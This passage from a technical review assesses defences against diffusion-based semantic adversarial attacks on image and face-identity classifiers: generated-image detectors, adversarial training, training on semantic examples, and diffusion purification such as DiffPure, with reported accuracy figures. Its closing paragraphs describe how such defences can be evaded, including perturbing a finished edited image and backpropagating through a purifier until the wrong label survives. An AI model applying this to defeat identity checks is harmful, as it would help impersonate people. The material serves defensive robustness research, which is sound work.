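*SemDiff* evades feature squeezing much better than the other diffusion attacks do, as expected from its mechanism. It has almost no advantage over them against SRNet, a detector trained on the attacks. Such training evidently helps, although SRNet still missed more than half of *SemDiff*'s images. The results don't include a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge either detector. A detector that rejects half of all attacks is much less useful if it also rejects a fifth of ordinary photographs.

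A defender could instead look for signs that a diffusion model made the image, since ST and Latent Masking both output generated images. Reconstruction-based detectors pass an image through a generative model and measure how much it changes. A generated image usually changes less than a real photograph, because the model can represent it well.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) reports that tiny perturbations make reconstruction-based detectors fail, that the perturbations transfer across detectors and image generators, and that neither adversarial training nor purification fixes the problem. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds the same weakness in versions that don't train a classifier. Both studies concern tiny perturbations rather than semantic edits, but an attacker might add such a perturbation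 to a finished ST image. Even a reliable detector would show only that a model generated or edited the picture, which isn't a reason to reject it on a website where many portraits are edited.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the defence into the classifier. In its standard form, it chooses the classifier's weights $\phi$ to solve

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\text{CE}\big(f_\phi(x+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

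For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner part looks for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ within the pixel budget. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the classifier still classifies the perturbed image correctly.

The classifier therefore trains only on images inside the budget. With a typical budget of 4/255, each colour value can change by at most 1.6% of its range. Darkening an eyebrow by 20% of the range changes those pixels almost 13 times as much, so the training offers no direct protection against it.

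Dai and colleagues tested their *SemDiff* images on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. It mislabelled 64.9% of the images made to fool the ResNet-50 and 63.8% of those made to fool the ViT. These results don't show how much the training helped. Attacks usually work less well on networks they didn't target, so an ordinary Inception-ResNet might have done just as well.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary Inception V3 and an adversarially trained Inception on images made with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Adversarial training reduced the attacks' success rates only slightly, from 47.1% to 43.3% for DiffAttack, 53.3% to 53.1% for ACA, and 68.3% to 66.8% for untargeted NatADiff. The trained network also made slightly fewer mistakes on unattacked images (5.8% against 7.6%), which could account for much of these differences.

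Chen and colleagues ran their score-based attack, which estimates gradients from the target's probabilities, on four adversarially trained classifiers: three versions of Inception V3 and one Inception-ResNet. The classifiers averaged 83.2% accuracy on unattacked photographs. Their accuracy fell to 15.5% with up to 360 queries per image and to 9.6% with up to 720. Adding guidance towards the most likely wrong class lowered it to 5.5%, but raised FID from 59.2 to 67.8.

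These averages are slightly lower than those for the eleven ordinary classifiers in the same study, which could suggest that adversarial training made things worse. But the ordinary group includes transformers and other networks that were harder to fool. When the comparison includes only Inception V3 networks, the adversarially trained ones keep slightly higher accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy left, ordinary Inception V3 | Accuracy left, average of three adversarially trained versions |
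|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 34.5% | 41.5% |
| ACA | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| NatADiff | 30.1% | 33.8% |
| APA-GC | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| Score-based, with the strongest guidance | 2.1% | 4.8% |

Adversarial training helps, but only by one to seven points. The smallest gaps mean little, because the transfer attacks used slightly different sets of surrogates for the two columns. The score-based attacker has a particular advantage, because it can find where the defence is weak by querying the defended classifier directly.

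Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images by more than it improves accuracy against semantic attacks. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three adversarially trained ResNet-50s with 55.6%, 64.0% and 67.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the *SemDiff* tests had 76.1%, which is roughly 9 to 20 points higher, though the two studies may not have used the same photographs.

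Diffusion models can also improve adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines generated training images with features from inside a diffusion model, which made classifiers more robust on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It mainly tests against AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, so the gains may not carry over to semantic attacks.

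### Training on semantic examples

One defence is to train the classifier on semantic adversarial examples. This worked fairly well in Hosseini and Poovendran's colour experiment, but Dai, Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as typically effective only against the attacks it includes. Training on altered colours may therefore not protect a classifier against altered facial features, such as noses.

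Colour shifts also take almost no time to produce, whereas diffusion attacks are slow. White-box ST takes about 31 seconds per image, so attacking each of the 4,263 training photographs in the face-identity task once would take some 36 hours. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier for 30 passes through the data, so making new examples for every pass would take about six weeks on one graphics card. One pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take more than a year. A defender could reuse a fixed set of examples, but the classifier might learn to resist those and still fail on new ones.

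Labels are a harder problem, because adversarial training assumes that an attacked image's original label is still correct. If Latent Masking has given a face somebody else's eyes and nose, training on it teaches the classifier that the composite is the original person. Enough such examples could lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, particularly of people who look alike. Someone would need to check the images before training, which is also slow.

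### Purification by a diffusion model

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans the image before classifying it. The best-known method, DiffPure, adds random noise up to an intermediate step $t^*$ and then denoises. If $x$ is the original photograph and $\delta$ is the attacker's change, the noisy image is

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;w .$$

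The added noise $w$ should drown out $\delta$ but leave enough of $x$ for the diffusion model to rebuild the picture.

At step 100 of the standard 1,000-step schedule, the noised image is about 0.95 times the original plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A pixel attack with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 0.063 on a scale from −1 to 1. After noising, this change is less than a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Darkening an eyebrow by 0.6 on the same scale leaves a difference of nearly twice the standard deviation across hundreds of neighbouring pixels, so the diffusion model will easily recover the darker eyebrow.

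The denoiser also tends to leave an edit such as a darker eyebrow in place, because it pulls images towards what looks natural and a darker eyebrow already looks natural. Raising $t^*$ to add enough noise to remove the edit would also erase other details, including those that identify the person.

Wang and colleagues expected their images to be hard to purify for this sort of reason, but they didn't test it. Dai, Wang and colleagues did test purifiers against AdvDiff, which the same lead researcher had helped to develop. The table shows accuracy after purification on CIFAR-10:

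| Purifier | AutoAttack (pixel) | PGD+EOT (pixel) | AdvDiff (latent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 71.0% | 46.8% | 21.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 75.5% | 68.2% | 23.2% |
| Anti-aliasing and super-resolution | 82.0% | 80.9% | 34.0% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 85.6% | 81.2% | 37.7% |

PGD+EOT takes repeated gradient steps through the purifier and averages over several random runs, so that one lucky draw of noise doesn't mislead it.

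Every purifier does far worse against AdvDiff than against either pixel attack. One likely reason is that AdvDiff's images came from Score SDE, a diffusion model that MimicDiffusion also used for purification in these tests. A purifier is unlikely to treat its own model's output as unnatural. Some of the failures may not reflect a weakness in the purifiers, however. AdvDiff generates images from scratch, and if an image no longer shows its intended class, a purifier should not restore that label.

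The last two rows show Dai, Wang and colleagues' own defence. It first replaces each pixel with a local average. On ImageNet, this average covers 14 neighbours and excludes the pixel itself, so a checkerboard perturbation of ±8 colour levels shrinks to about ±1. A diffusion model trained for super-resolution then restores the detail. The defence beats the older purifiers, but the blurred picture guides the restoration, so any edit wider than a few pixels remains.

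Purification can make an attack more successful. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, Collins and colleagues found that DiffPure lowered DiffAttack's average success rate from 47.2% to 40.7% but raised ACA's from 52.9% to 57.3%. The purifier itself changes the picture, which can cause new mistakes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely restore the original input.

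The accuracy figures for pixel attacks may be too high. A common test called BPDA avoids computing the purifier's gradients by assuming that its output is about the same as its input. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities*, this assumption works for JPEG and simple filters but fails for diffusion purifiers, which noticeably change even clean images. In Dai, Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 81.6% accuracy under BPDA but only 46.8% under PGD+EOT. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also warns of a false sense of robustness against gradient-based attacks. Results for the anti-aliasing defence need the same caution, because its first step blocks gradients and the researchers attacked only the diffusion part.

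Thorough testing takes a lot of computing time. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that a successful pixel attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics cards and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after 100 iterations. Because the purifier adds random noise, an image that passes once may fail the next time. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, list backpropagation through purifiers one segment at a time as an established image-attack technique. An ST attacker could use it to include the purifier in the fine-tuning loop and keep editing until the label stayed wrong after purification.
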